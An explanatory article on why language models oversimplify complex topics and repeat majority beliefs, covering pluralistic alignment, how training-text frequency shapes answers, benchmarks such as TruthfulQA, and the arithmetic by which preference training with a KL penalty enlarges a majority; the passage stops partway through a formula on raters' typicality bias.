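# Why language models oversimplify complex topics and repeat majority beliefs

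## What the two tendencies are and when they count as errors

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, estimating which piece is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them about subjects such as medicine, history and politics. Their answers often leave out the conditions and exceptions that made a claim accurate. They also tend to present one common view where people, or experts, disagree.

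Oversimplification means leaving out conditions, exceptions, uncertainty or disagreement that change what a claim means. Every short answer leaves something out, and most omissions do no harm. Suppose a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in patients over 60. An assistant can omit the name of the hospital without losing anything a reader needs. But if it omits the age limit and reports only that the drug lowers blood pressure, a 35-year-old reader will think the finding covers people the trial never studied. This error doesn't involve repeating a majority belief, because the assistant left out part of a single trial's result.

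Majority reproduction means giving the most common view more often, or with more weight, than its share of a population warrants. It can happen even when answers are correct and complete. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked leading models to write about a famous physicist. Einstein came up most often, and the answers covered only about 6 per cent of the physicists on Wikipedia's list. When asked repeatedly to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, the models gave only Euclid's classical proof in ten attempts, although mathematicians know at least 200. Euclid's proof is complete and correct, and textbooks presumably print it more than any other, but surely not every time. Students who want to learn several proof techniques need to see other proofs too. Those who only want to be convinced do not, and Kirsten and colleagues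 accept that a standard answer is often the useful one.

### From text prediction to an assistant

Developers make an assistant in two stages. They first train a model on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Anthropic's *How AI gets its character* calls the resulting base model a "document completer". Given the opening lines of a newspaper column about inequality, it continues the column. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into something that answers questions. They train it on examples of good replies and commonly add preference training, in which people choose between pairs of answers and developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer people chose.

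A model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than retrieving a fixed reply stored during either stage. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it draws one according to those probabilities. A complete answer therefore has a probability too, and the same question can get different answers. If a model gives one answer a 99 per cent probability, about ten in every thousand people who ask the question will get a different one.

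A developer can also set the software to always choose the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. On a multiple-choice question, the software then gives an answer with a probability of 55 per cent every time, even if the model's probabilities match public opinion exactly.

### One question, three ways of answering it

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), a paper on how preference training amplifies majority opinions, describes a hypothetical survey about the best way to reduce income inequality. In the survey, 55 per cent of respondents favour raising the minimum wage, 20 per cent wider access to education and job training, 15 per cent a universal basic income, and 10 per cent lower taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation. Suppose a thousand people ask each of three models the same question.

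A single-answer model names the minimum wage in all thousand answers, so the proposals chosen by the other 45 per cent of the public never appear. A proportional model names the minimum wage in about 550 answers, education in 200, basic income in 150 and tax cuts in 100. A full-list model gives everybody the same longer answer, with all four proposals, the reasons for each and the share of the public that supports it.

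Only the single-answer model shows majority reproduction, but the proportional model can still oversimplify. Getting the shares right over a thousand conversations does little for someone who has only one of them. A person who asks once and reads only "lower taxes on the wealthy" learns nothing about the views of the other 90 per cent of the public. That answer oversimplifies because it leaves out disagreement that changes what the claim means.

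The single-answer model also has an advantage when a test scores models by how often their answers match that of a respondent picked at random. Naming the minimum wage every time matches 55 per cent of the time, while answering in proportion matches only 37.5 per cent of the time (0.55² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10²). Grading models on single best guesses therefore rewards the one that ignores the minority, which is right if a best guess is all the test asks for. The guess becomes misleading when people read it as a description of how opinion is distributed.

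What a model should do instead depends on how it is used. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism, which it defines as a system's capacity to represent diverse values and perspectives.

Overton pluralism requires an answer to present every reasonable position on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The full-list model meets this standard and suits advice and explanation, where the person asking has yet to decide. Someone still has to decide how much support a position needs to be included. A minimum of 15 per cent would exclude tax cuts,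 which one respondent in ten supports. With no minimum, a fringe idea can be presented as equal to a well-supported one, a fault that critics of journalism call false balance. To remedy this, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support for each position, which is why the full-list model gives percentages.

Distributional pluralism requires a model to give each answer as often as a chosen population gives it, as the proportional model does. This is useful to a researcher who wants to test a questionnaire on simulated respondents before paying real ones, because a thousand sampled answers should resemble the answers of a thousand people. It works badly for a customer-service line, where two callers with the same problem should get the same answer. A proportional model also repeats harmful opinions at whatever rate people hold them.

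Steerable pluralism requires a model to answer faithfully from a perspective that the user specifies. Asked for the view of somebody who puts economic growth first, a steerable model might argue well for the tax cuts. This is useful to a debater or a writer working in another person's voice. But the same model can still name the minimum wage to every user who doesn't specify a perspective. A changed answer is also weak evidence that the model has represented the perspective faithfully. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, warn that a group's label may trigger an exaggerated association, and they recommend comparing the model's answers with those that members of the group have actually given.

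A longer list of positions is not necessarily a better one. Wu and Bodhwani test an Overton-style answer on two measures. Coverage is the share of people's real positions that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's positions that real people hold. If the survey found four positions, and an answer lists two of them (the minimum wage and education) plus a scheme that nobody in the survey supports, its coverage is two out of four and its validity is two out of three. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two 2026 benchmarks, OvertonBench and PluralEval, that test models this way by comparing their answers with viewpoints gathered from people.

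### Whose common view

The 55 per cent in the example are members of the public who answered a survey. People also use "the common view" to mean the view of most experts or most raters, or the view found in most documents, and these can all differ.

A survey of the public doesn't show what a panel of economists would say. The economists might rank education first, split evenly, or object that the four options work on different timescales.

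The share of documents that express a view can differ widely from the share of people who hold it. Suppose that 55 per cent of people support the minimum wage, 20 per cent education, 15 per cent basic income and 10 per cent tax cuts, and that each supporter of basic income writes five web pages while everyone else writes one. Every 100 people would then produce 160 pages, and 75 of those, or 47 per cent, would favour basic income. Sorensen and colleagues point out that training on text prediction encourages a model to give an answer about as often as it occurs in the training data. A base model that learned these pages perfectly would therefore favour basic income, which matches the documents but misrepresents the public.

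In preference training, people called raters choose between answers. They judge pieces of writing, so a rater who favours tax cuts may well pick a clear paragraph on the minimum wage over a muddled one on taxes. They can choose only among the answers they are shown. Wu and Bodhwani observe that a diverse group of raters may still see only a narrow range of opinions, and in that case the majority's choice partly reflects what the model produced.

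So anyone who claims that a model repeats the majority belief has to specify which population they mean. A model could favour a view that is most common in its training documents but not among the public.

### Measuring the gap with total variation distance

Once the population is fixed, a single number can express how far a model's answers depart from it. Total variation distance compares two distributions, P and Q, over the same set of answers:

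TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The measure is half the sum, over every answer y, of the absolute difference between y's two shares. The sum is halved because every point of excess on one answer is a point missing from another, so the sum counts both. The result runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. It equals the share of answers in one distribution that would have to change to match the other.

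For the single-answer model, the differences are 45, 20, 15 and 10 points, which add up to 90. Half of that is 45 points, or 0.45. The table shows the same calculation for the proportional model and three others, one of which copies the imaginary web pages.

| Source of the answers | Minimum wage | Education | Basic income | Tax cuts | Distance from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, in the survey | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0 |
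| Single-answer model | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Proportional model | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0 |
| Model that omits tax cuts | 65% | 20% | 15% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Model that evens out the shares | 45% | 25% | 18% | 12% | 0.10 |
| Model that copies the documents | 34% | 13% | 47% | 6% | 0.32 |

Of the two models at 0.10, one enlarges the majority and erases a position that a tenth of the public holds, while the other shrinks the majority but keeps every position. Wu and Bodhwani recommend a separate check for missing answers for this reason. Studying majority reproduction also requires looking at the majority's own share, because the distance doesn't show whether a model overstates or understates it.

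Averages over a whole population can mislead in a similar way. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equal-sized groups answer a question with two options, and 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still produces an overall split of 50/50, so its distance from the population as a whole is 0, even though its distance from each group is 0.6.

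Deciding what counts as the model's distribution is also difficult. A researcher can read off the probabilities of the answer options, ask the question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state percentages. Wu and Bodhwani rightly treat these as separate measurements, since the results can differ. A model might put public support for the minimum wage at 55 per cent when asked about the survey, yet recommend the minimum wage 99 times in 100 when asked what is best. The full-list model has a distance of 0 if the researcher scores the percentages it prints. Scoring its recommendations instead leaves the distance undefined, because the model never picks a proposal.

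### Settled facts, misconceptions and disputes over values

A model whose distance from the public is 0 can still give bad answers. The tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, but many people think that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun, which actually happens in early January. Suppose that 60 per cent of the public held this mistaken view. A single-answer model that followed them would always be wrong, and a proportional model would be wrong 60 per cent of the time, even though it matched the public perfectly. The model should follow the astronomers and always give the tilt as the cause. That overstates the tilt's share among the public, but the public is the wrong population to match on this question.

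Condorcet's jury theorem helps explain why some majorities deserve trust and others do not. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority will then be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Taking the majority answer amplifies the individuals' tendency to be right or wrong. Scientists who test a claim by separate methods come fairly close to the first case, whereas people who all picked up the same half-remembered explanation at school are neither independent nor likely to be right. Experts can also agree on the wrong answer. Kirsten and colleagues cite work by Zollman on research communities that converge too early and settle on the worse of two theories. A majority of experts is therefore strong evidence, but how strong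 depends on how they came to agree.

Following the majority also makes sense where the disagreement is mostly error. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed with one another 37 per cent of the time, and researchers attributed much of that to random noise. A model that reproduced every careless choice in proportion would preserve mistakes, and Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that giving the majority some extra weight can help in such cases.

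Sorensen and colleagues' definitions are a little loose on this point. They count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. Taken literally, the second condition would make a misconception correct if it were widespread enough. Their definition of a reasonable answer has the same problem, since a significant part of the public may agree on something plainly false. They do allow for further restrictions on what counts as reasonable, and for factual questions, verification surely has to take priority over how many people agree.

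Disputes over values are different, because no count or experiment can give the correct answer. The question about inequality is partly a dispute over values. Evidence can show whether a higher minimum wage narrows the income gap and by how much, and an assistant should report what economists have found and under what conditions. But which policy is best also depends on how much one cares about employment, tax levels or personal independence, and 55 per cent support does not make one weighting of these the right one.

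Some developers have written a version of this distinction into their rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, calls for factual accuracy on politically sensitive topics, and for several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. Anthropic's guidance on political even-handedness adds that the model should be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. Someone must still judge whether consensus is lacking, and a 55/20/15/10 split is not enough to decide that, because the same numbers could come from a public that disagrees about values, experts with incomplete evidence, or inattentive raters.

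## How the frequency of claims in training text shapes answers

A base model learns by predicting text, and its training treats facts, misconceptions and opinions alike. Suppose the training text contains 100 passages with the words "cracking your knuckles causes". In 90 of them the next word is "arthritis", which is a misconception. In the other ten it is "no", as in "no lasting harm". Each time the model reaches this point, the training procedure applies a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually follows, and adjusts the model to reduce it. If the model gives "arthritis" a probability of q and "no" the remainder, its average penalty over the 100 passages is

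L(q) = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

The average loss is smallest, at about 0.33, when q, the probability given to "arthritis", is 0.9. Giving the two words equal probability raises the loss to 0.69. Giving "arthritis" 99 per cent raises it to 0.47, because the ten passages with "no" then each add a very large loss. An ideal predictor therefore gives the misconception 90 per cent, and it would do the same if the claim were true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model as an approximation of the distribution of its training text, which inevitably contains errors and half-truths.

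The 90 per cent is a share of passages, not of the people who believe the claim, and the two shares can differ widely. For example, *DISCO* (2025), a paper on steering models' outputs, notes that models asked which company makes the objectively best razor often answer "Gillette", probably because the training text contains so many copies of its advertising slogan. The slogan is common because of the company's marketing budget, so its frequency is weak evidence of how many people hold the opinion or whether it is right.

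The truth of a claim can still have some indirect influence on a model's answers. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent rule, the models gave the correct solution 44 to 49 per cent of the probability, close to the 50 per cent expected from its frequency. When these consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions four to one, the models assigned the wrong solution a higher probability in 90 per cent of pairs. But when the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) gave the correct solution 59 per cent of the probability, even against all the possible errors combined.

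A popular misconception resembles the consistent rule, because everyone who repeats it makes the same mistake. The comparison is only suggestive. Krestnikov's models were tiny by current standards, and one consistent error, which corrupted a single step of the working, lost some probability to the correct answer.

### From probabilities to answers

The software that draws each word can sharpen or flatten the model's probabilities with a setting called temperature, T. If the model gives word i a probability of pᵢ, the software draws it with probability

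pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all possible next words. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "arthritis" become 81 to 1, and its probability rises from 90 to 98.8 per cent. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability approaches 100 per cent. Always taking the likeliest word, known as greedy decoding, has the same result. Out of a thousand people who ask, about 100 get the correct answer at a temperature of 1, 12 get it at 0.5, and nobody gets it under greedy decoding.

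An ideal predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 repeats majority claims only as often as they appear in the training documents. Lowering the temperature makes the same model repeat them more often than that.

Greedy decoding can also favour a minority claim that has a fixed wording. Suppose 60 per cent of passages reject a misconception, split evenly among three phrasings that start with different words, while the other 40 per cent repeat it in one stock phrase. A model that has learned these frequencies will produce the stock phrase, because its first word has a probability of 40 per cent, against 20 for each alternative. Slogans and proverbs have this advantage, and so does a correct answer when the mistakes differ from one another. Under greedy decoding, Krestnikov's largest main models solved 53 per cent of test problems after training on random errors, but only 36 per cent after training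 on a consistent error.

### TruthfulQA and repeated misconceptions

*TruthfulQA*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), was the first systematic test of whether models repeat misconceptions. It looked for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely under the training distribution. The researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They selected 437 of these by trying candidate questions on the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and dropping those it consistently got right. They wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model. The models answered with greedy decoding, and the researchers judged the answers.

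The best-performing model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for a human participant with internet access. The test counted "no comment" as truthful, so the gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21 per cent for GPT-3 and 87 per cent for the participant.

Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that mirrors reflect light, while the largest model's answer was that you would have seven years of bad luck. This is expected if models that predict text better are also better at reproducing popular errors.

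Large models might have done worse on the questions for some other reason, particularly since the researchers had selected many of the questions against GPT-3. To check, they turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, and larger models did better on these versions. GPT-Neo/J also got worse with size, although nobody had selected questions against it. Imitation therefore seems a good explanation for much of the decline, but small models also benefited from saying less. And because greedy decoding shows only the likeliest answer, a model that assigned a misconception a probability of 51 per cent would give the same wrong answer as one that assigned it 90 per cent.

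Lin and colleagues' appendix reports higher scores for several models released shortly after the test, though still well below the human participant's. Later scores are hard to compare with the original 58 per cent. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that TruthfulQA has ended up in training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorised answers. The scoring has also changed. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) averages two multiple-choice scores. The test's creators now recommend a choice between the best correct answer and the best incorrect one, where guessing earns 50 per cent.

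In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed a base model through its training by testing saved versions of OLMo 3, which its developers publish along with its training data. They gave each version correctly labeled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested it on misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Accuracy jumped up and down between versions instead of rising steadily, so more training on text didn't reliably improve the model's ability to separate what is true from what sounds true. Wen and colleagues suspect that shallow patterns learned early keep competing with more general ones for the model's limited capacity.

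Frequency is one of the patterns that language models learn early in training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) followed a small OLMo 2 model through its first 1,000 training steps on nine kinds of comparison, such as which of two countries is larger. In all nine, the main influence on the model's choice was how often the training text mentioned each item.

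### Facts that few documents mention

A fact can also be undisputed but rare in training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to thousands of trivia questions. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 per cent of the questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55 per cent of those with about 10,000.

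People who could see the background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that models don't struggle with these questions simply because they are harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on questions for which they had deleted many documents, which is good evidence that how often a fact appears in training text affects accuracy. They estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts through size alone.

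Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with 14,000 questions, using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a version of GPT-3 scored 19 per cent and a far smaller model 15 per cent, so size mainly helped with popular facts. Retrieving text for the model to read helped more. With a relevant passage, a model with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on these questions, although a misleading passage could make a large model worse on popular ones.

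Only some of these errors come from repeating the majority. Mallen and colleagues noticed that when a type of question has few possible answers, models often give the most common one, such as "red" when asked for a colour. Models also make errors that no majority believes, such as invented birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a base model whose probabilities match its training text must invent some arbitrary facts of this kind. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

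### Whether frequent facts still displace rare ones

The best current models have learned most of the rare facts that researchers test. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as recalled if the model could also answer several differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. But without reasoning first, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6 per cent of its stored facts from the most viewed pages and 63.3 per cent from the least viewed. Letting it reason before answering narrowed this gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Leading models still do worse on rare facts, but Kandpal and Mallen's teams' 2022 explanation that models fail to learn such facts needs revising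 for these models.

When a model can't recall a fact, it may give a more familiar one instead. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) trained models on artificial data in which one fact appeared more often than a competing one. The error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio, so going from 10:1 to 100:1 raised the error rate as much as going from 1:1 to 10:1. Larger models made more of these errors. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), errors driven by a strong association made up 14 per cent of a small Llama model's answers about the most popular subjects, but 1 per cent of its answers about the least popular. The model mostly made things up when asked about obscure subjects.

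Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested whether popular wrong answers displace correct ones by changing the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. When every wrong option was more famous than the right one, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1 to 58.7 per cent and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8 to 55.4. These drops are more informative than the study's headline figure, a correlation of −0.89 between a chosen option's popularity and its correctness, because when all the wrong options are famous, every mistake must be a popular choice. Several smaller models were no less accurate under the same conditions.

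*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ElephantBench, the closest test of majority and minority accounts. It contains 1,094 questions on which reputable sources disagree, such as whether Mary Leakey discovered the Laetoli footprints in 1975 or 1978. Each model had instructions to give every value it recalled and to say that sources differ. None of the 32 models gave both dates for the footprints. The best model overall, Kimi K3, gave both accounts 52.4 per cent of the time and only one 45.3 per cent of the time.

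Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each account in a public collection of web text, because most developers don't disclose their training data. Models gave more one-sided answers when more documents supported the more common account, and more complete answers when more documents supported the rarer one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the share of complete answers by less than half a point in the four models tested, so random sampling did little to recover the missing account. Reasoning raised that share by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol but sometimes made small models' answers less complete. One small model gave both reported dates of Marilyn Monroe's death without reasoning, but denied that any reputable source disagreed about the date when it used reasoning.

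Some one-sided answers are acceptable. Mother Teresa's two "birth dates", for example, are the dates of her birth and her baptism, and an assistant can reasonably give only the first. The test is most relevant to oversimplification when the second account would change what a reader concludes.

### How filtering and removing duplicates change the frequencies

Before training a model on web text, developers remove duplicates, discard pages that a quality filter scores poorly and repeat sources they trust. Each step changes how often different claims appear in the training text.

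Suppose 60 of the 90 passages that blame arthritis on knuckle cracking are copies of one article. Keeping only one copy leaves 31 passages with the misconception and ten correct ones, which lowers the misconception's share from 90 to 76 per cent. If a quality filter then removes 20 of the 31, the share falls to 52 per cent. If the developer also includes an encyclopaedia five times, and one of the ten correct passages comes from it, the share falls to 44 per cent and greedy decoding switches to the correct answer, even though public opinion has not changed.

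The steps developers use to prepare training data can also erase a legitimate minority account. Pan and colleagues built ElephantBench from pages that a standard quality filter had rejected, because those pages contain rare facts that filtering removes. They also note that developers often repeat Wikipedia in training data, which may be why models gave both accounts more often for prominent people and events than for prices or local government. Removing duplicates has little effect on a misconception that thousands of people have put in their own words.

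### What frequency does not explain

The probability a model gives a word depends on all the text before it, so a claim with a 10 per cent share overall can have a much larger share in some contexts. After "a rheumatologist explains that cracking your knuckles causes", the correct continuation might well be the more likely one. This is why models can often describe a minority view on request. Calderon and colleagues' models supplied rare facts when shown the original passage, and 30 of Pan and colleagues' 32 models gave both the lower and the higher estimate of deaths from the 1918 flu. A view's absence from the default answer is weak evidence that the model never learned it.

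Models can also learn to weigh sources differently. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) studied models whose training data confirmed one source's claims and contradicted another's. According to a summary of this line of work in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), the models absorbed more from the reliable source, which simply counting claims would not predict. This is harder to learn from ordinary training text, which usually lacks labels showing each document's source. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of how models judge sources, argues that models must therefore tell sources apart mainly by style, and a confident falsehood can be written in the style of a reliable source.

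Frequency alone also can't explain how finished assistants behave. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training reduces common misconceptions, although the pretraining text stays the same. If an assistant at a temperature of 1 gives an answer 99 times in 100, but that answer appears in only 55 per cent of the relevant text, something after the first stage of training must have concentrated its answers.

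## How training on human preferences enlarges a majority

Preference training can make an assistant give one answer almost every time, even when many raters preferred another. This results from the arithmetic of the training and would happen even if every rater were careful and the training worked perfectly. Raters also tend to choose familiar wording, which concentrates the answers further.

The standard way to train a model on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a model that developers have already trained on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning). This reference model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone asks for a drink suggestion, and one answer suggests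 coffee while the other suggests tea. Suppose 80 per cent of raters pick coffee.

Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to turn these choices into scores. It relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these chances match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If a share p of raters picks A, the best-fitting difference is

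r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The scores for coffee and tea differ by ln 4, or about 1.39, so anyone who knows the formula can recover the 80/20 split from them.

In the last step, developers train the assistant to give answers with high scores. If they maximised the average score and did nothing else, the assistant would suggest coffee every time, because every suggestion of tea would lower the average. The same would happen with a split of 51 to 49, as Xiao and colleagues point out. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which also limits how far the assistant can exploit mistakes in the reward model. Training maximises

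average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability that the assistant gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the same answer, and β is the weight of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the assistant concentrates on answers that the reference model seldom gave.

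### How an 80/20 split becomes a million to one

With only two answers, a little calculus gives the best trade-off. Let q be the assistant's probability of giving answer A, and q₀ the reference model's. Raising q slightly increases the average reward in proportion to r(A) − r(B). It increases the penalty in proportion to β times the gap between the assistant's log odds and the reference model's. At the optimum the gain equals the cost:

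r(A) − r(B) = β × [ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(q₀ / (1 − q₀))]

Replacing the left side with ln(p / (1 − p)), dividing by β and removing the logarithms gives

q / (1 − q) = q₀ / (1 − q₀) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The assistant's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues, who prove this result, report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, raters' odds of 4 to 1 give the assistant odds of 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1. The table shows how often the assistant gives answer A for several splits and values of β, with the same reference model.

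| Raters who choose A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At a β of 0.1, a near-tie survives, though with a larger majority. At 0.01, the assistant's answers no longer show whether 55 or 80 per cent of raters agreed. That information can matter a great deal to, for example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, a case Xiao and colleagues give, because the right decision depends on how many customers want each.

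The result extends to longer lists of answers, such as those in the survey on income inequality, in which 55 per cent of respondents chose the minimum wage and 20 per cent education. If raters held the same views as the respondents and the reference model gave all four proposals equally often, a β of 0.1 would produce an assistant that names the minimum wage 99.996 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the raters' choices between pairs match their overall shares, so that 73 per cent of them choose the minimum wage over education (55 out of 75). But a group may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no set of scores fits all its choices.

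Majorities can form over methods as well as opinions. In another example from Slocum and colleagues, 60 per cent of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use classical constructions and 40 per cent use coordinates. With a β of 0.1 and a reference model that uses both methods equally often, the trained model would use coordinates in only about one attempt in 59. If the problem can be solved only with coordinates, nearly every attempt would fail.

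Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. In the ideal case, it gives the same result as RLHF, so the same formula applies.

### What the calculation assumes

The reference model is rarely neutral between two answers, and its initial preference can determine which one the assistant usually gives after preference training. Suppose the reference model gives answer A only 10 per cent of the time because few training documents support it. With a β of 0.1, preference training raises A to 86.5 per cent if 60 per cent of raters prefer it. If 51 per cent prefer it, training raises A to only 14 per cent, so the assistant still usually gives the answer that most raters rejected.

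Xiao and colleagues analysed this influence in 2024. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. If the reference model suggests coffee 90 per cent of the time, the trained assistant does too, even when β is 1 and raters are evenly split between coffee and tea. An answer that has zero probability in the reference model stays at zero whatever raters think of it. The bias remains even when the reward model's scores represent people's preferences perfectly.

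Xiao and colleagues also tested two small open models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, to see whether real reference models are this lopsided. When they compared the probabilities of two answers to the same question, one answer often had nearly all of the pair's total. They suspect that length is part of the reason, because every additional word lowers the probability of the complete answer. This makes the experiment weak evidence about opinions. A model can word a recommendation of tea in thousands of ways, and the probability that it recommends tea is the sum over all of them. One long paragraph about tea can therefore be very improbable even if the model recommends tea half the time.

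The calculation also assumes that the raters' disagreement is genuine, but the reward model gives coffee the same lead whether a fifth of raters prefer tea or a fifth chose it because they misread the question. Enlarging the majority helps when the minority's choices are mistakes. With a β of 0.1, raters who are right 60 per cent of the time produce an assistant that is right 98 per cent of the time. The same formula turns a 60/40 split over values into 98/2, even though the 40 per cent have made no mistake.

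The formula describes the ideal end point of training, which real training may not reach. Developers can stop early to keep more of the reference model's variety, but Xiao and colleagues point out that the target is still biased. Falling short of the optimum doesn't always help minorities either. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model cannot represent the ideal distribution, a small β drives it towards a narrower one that still earns a high reward. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because dividing every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. The 99.9999 per cent is best read as the method's target under the stated conditions, not as an estimate for any particular assistant.

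### Whether the penalty is to blame

Both Xiao's and Slocum's teams attribute the bias to the KL penalty, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure comes from maximising the average reward and that the penalty opposes it. The formula supports this account of the cause. As β falls towards zero, the majority's share approaches 100 per cent, and as β rises, the raters' odds have less effect. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports a compatible result for planning tasks. Without a penalty, the variety of a model's outputs keeps declining. Adding one preserves some variety but lowers accuracy on the training problems.

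A more sensible objection to the penalty is that one number, β, controls both how much the assistant learns from the ratings and how much it enlarges the raters' majority. A developer who wants the assistant to reflect the raters' 80/20 split can set β to 1. But the reference model's odds then count as much as the raters', and the assistant learns much less from the ratings because it stays so close to the reference model. With a β of 0.1, the ratings have plenty of influence, but the minority's view almost disappears from the assistant's answers.

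*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under a KL penalty, the ideal model gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could give, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but a probability of one in a million satisfies it, and users would almost never see an answer that rare.

### Raters' preference for typical text

Under the formula above, evenly divided raters leave the reference model's odds unchanged. In practice, raters may still favour the more conventional of two equally good answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They connect it to findings in psychology that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful and better written.

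To represent the bias, they add a term to the reward:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y) + ε

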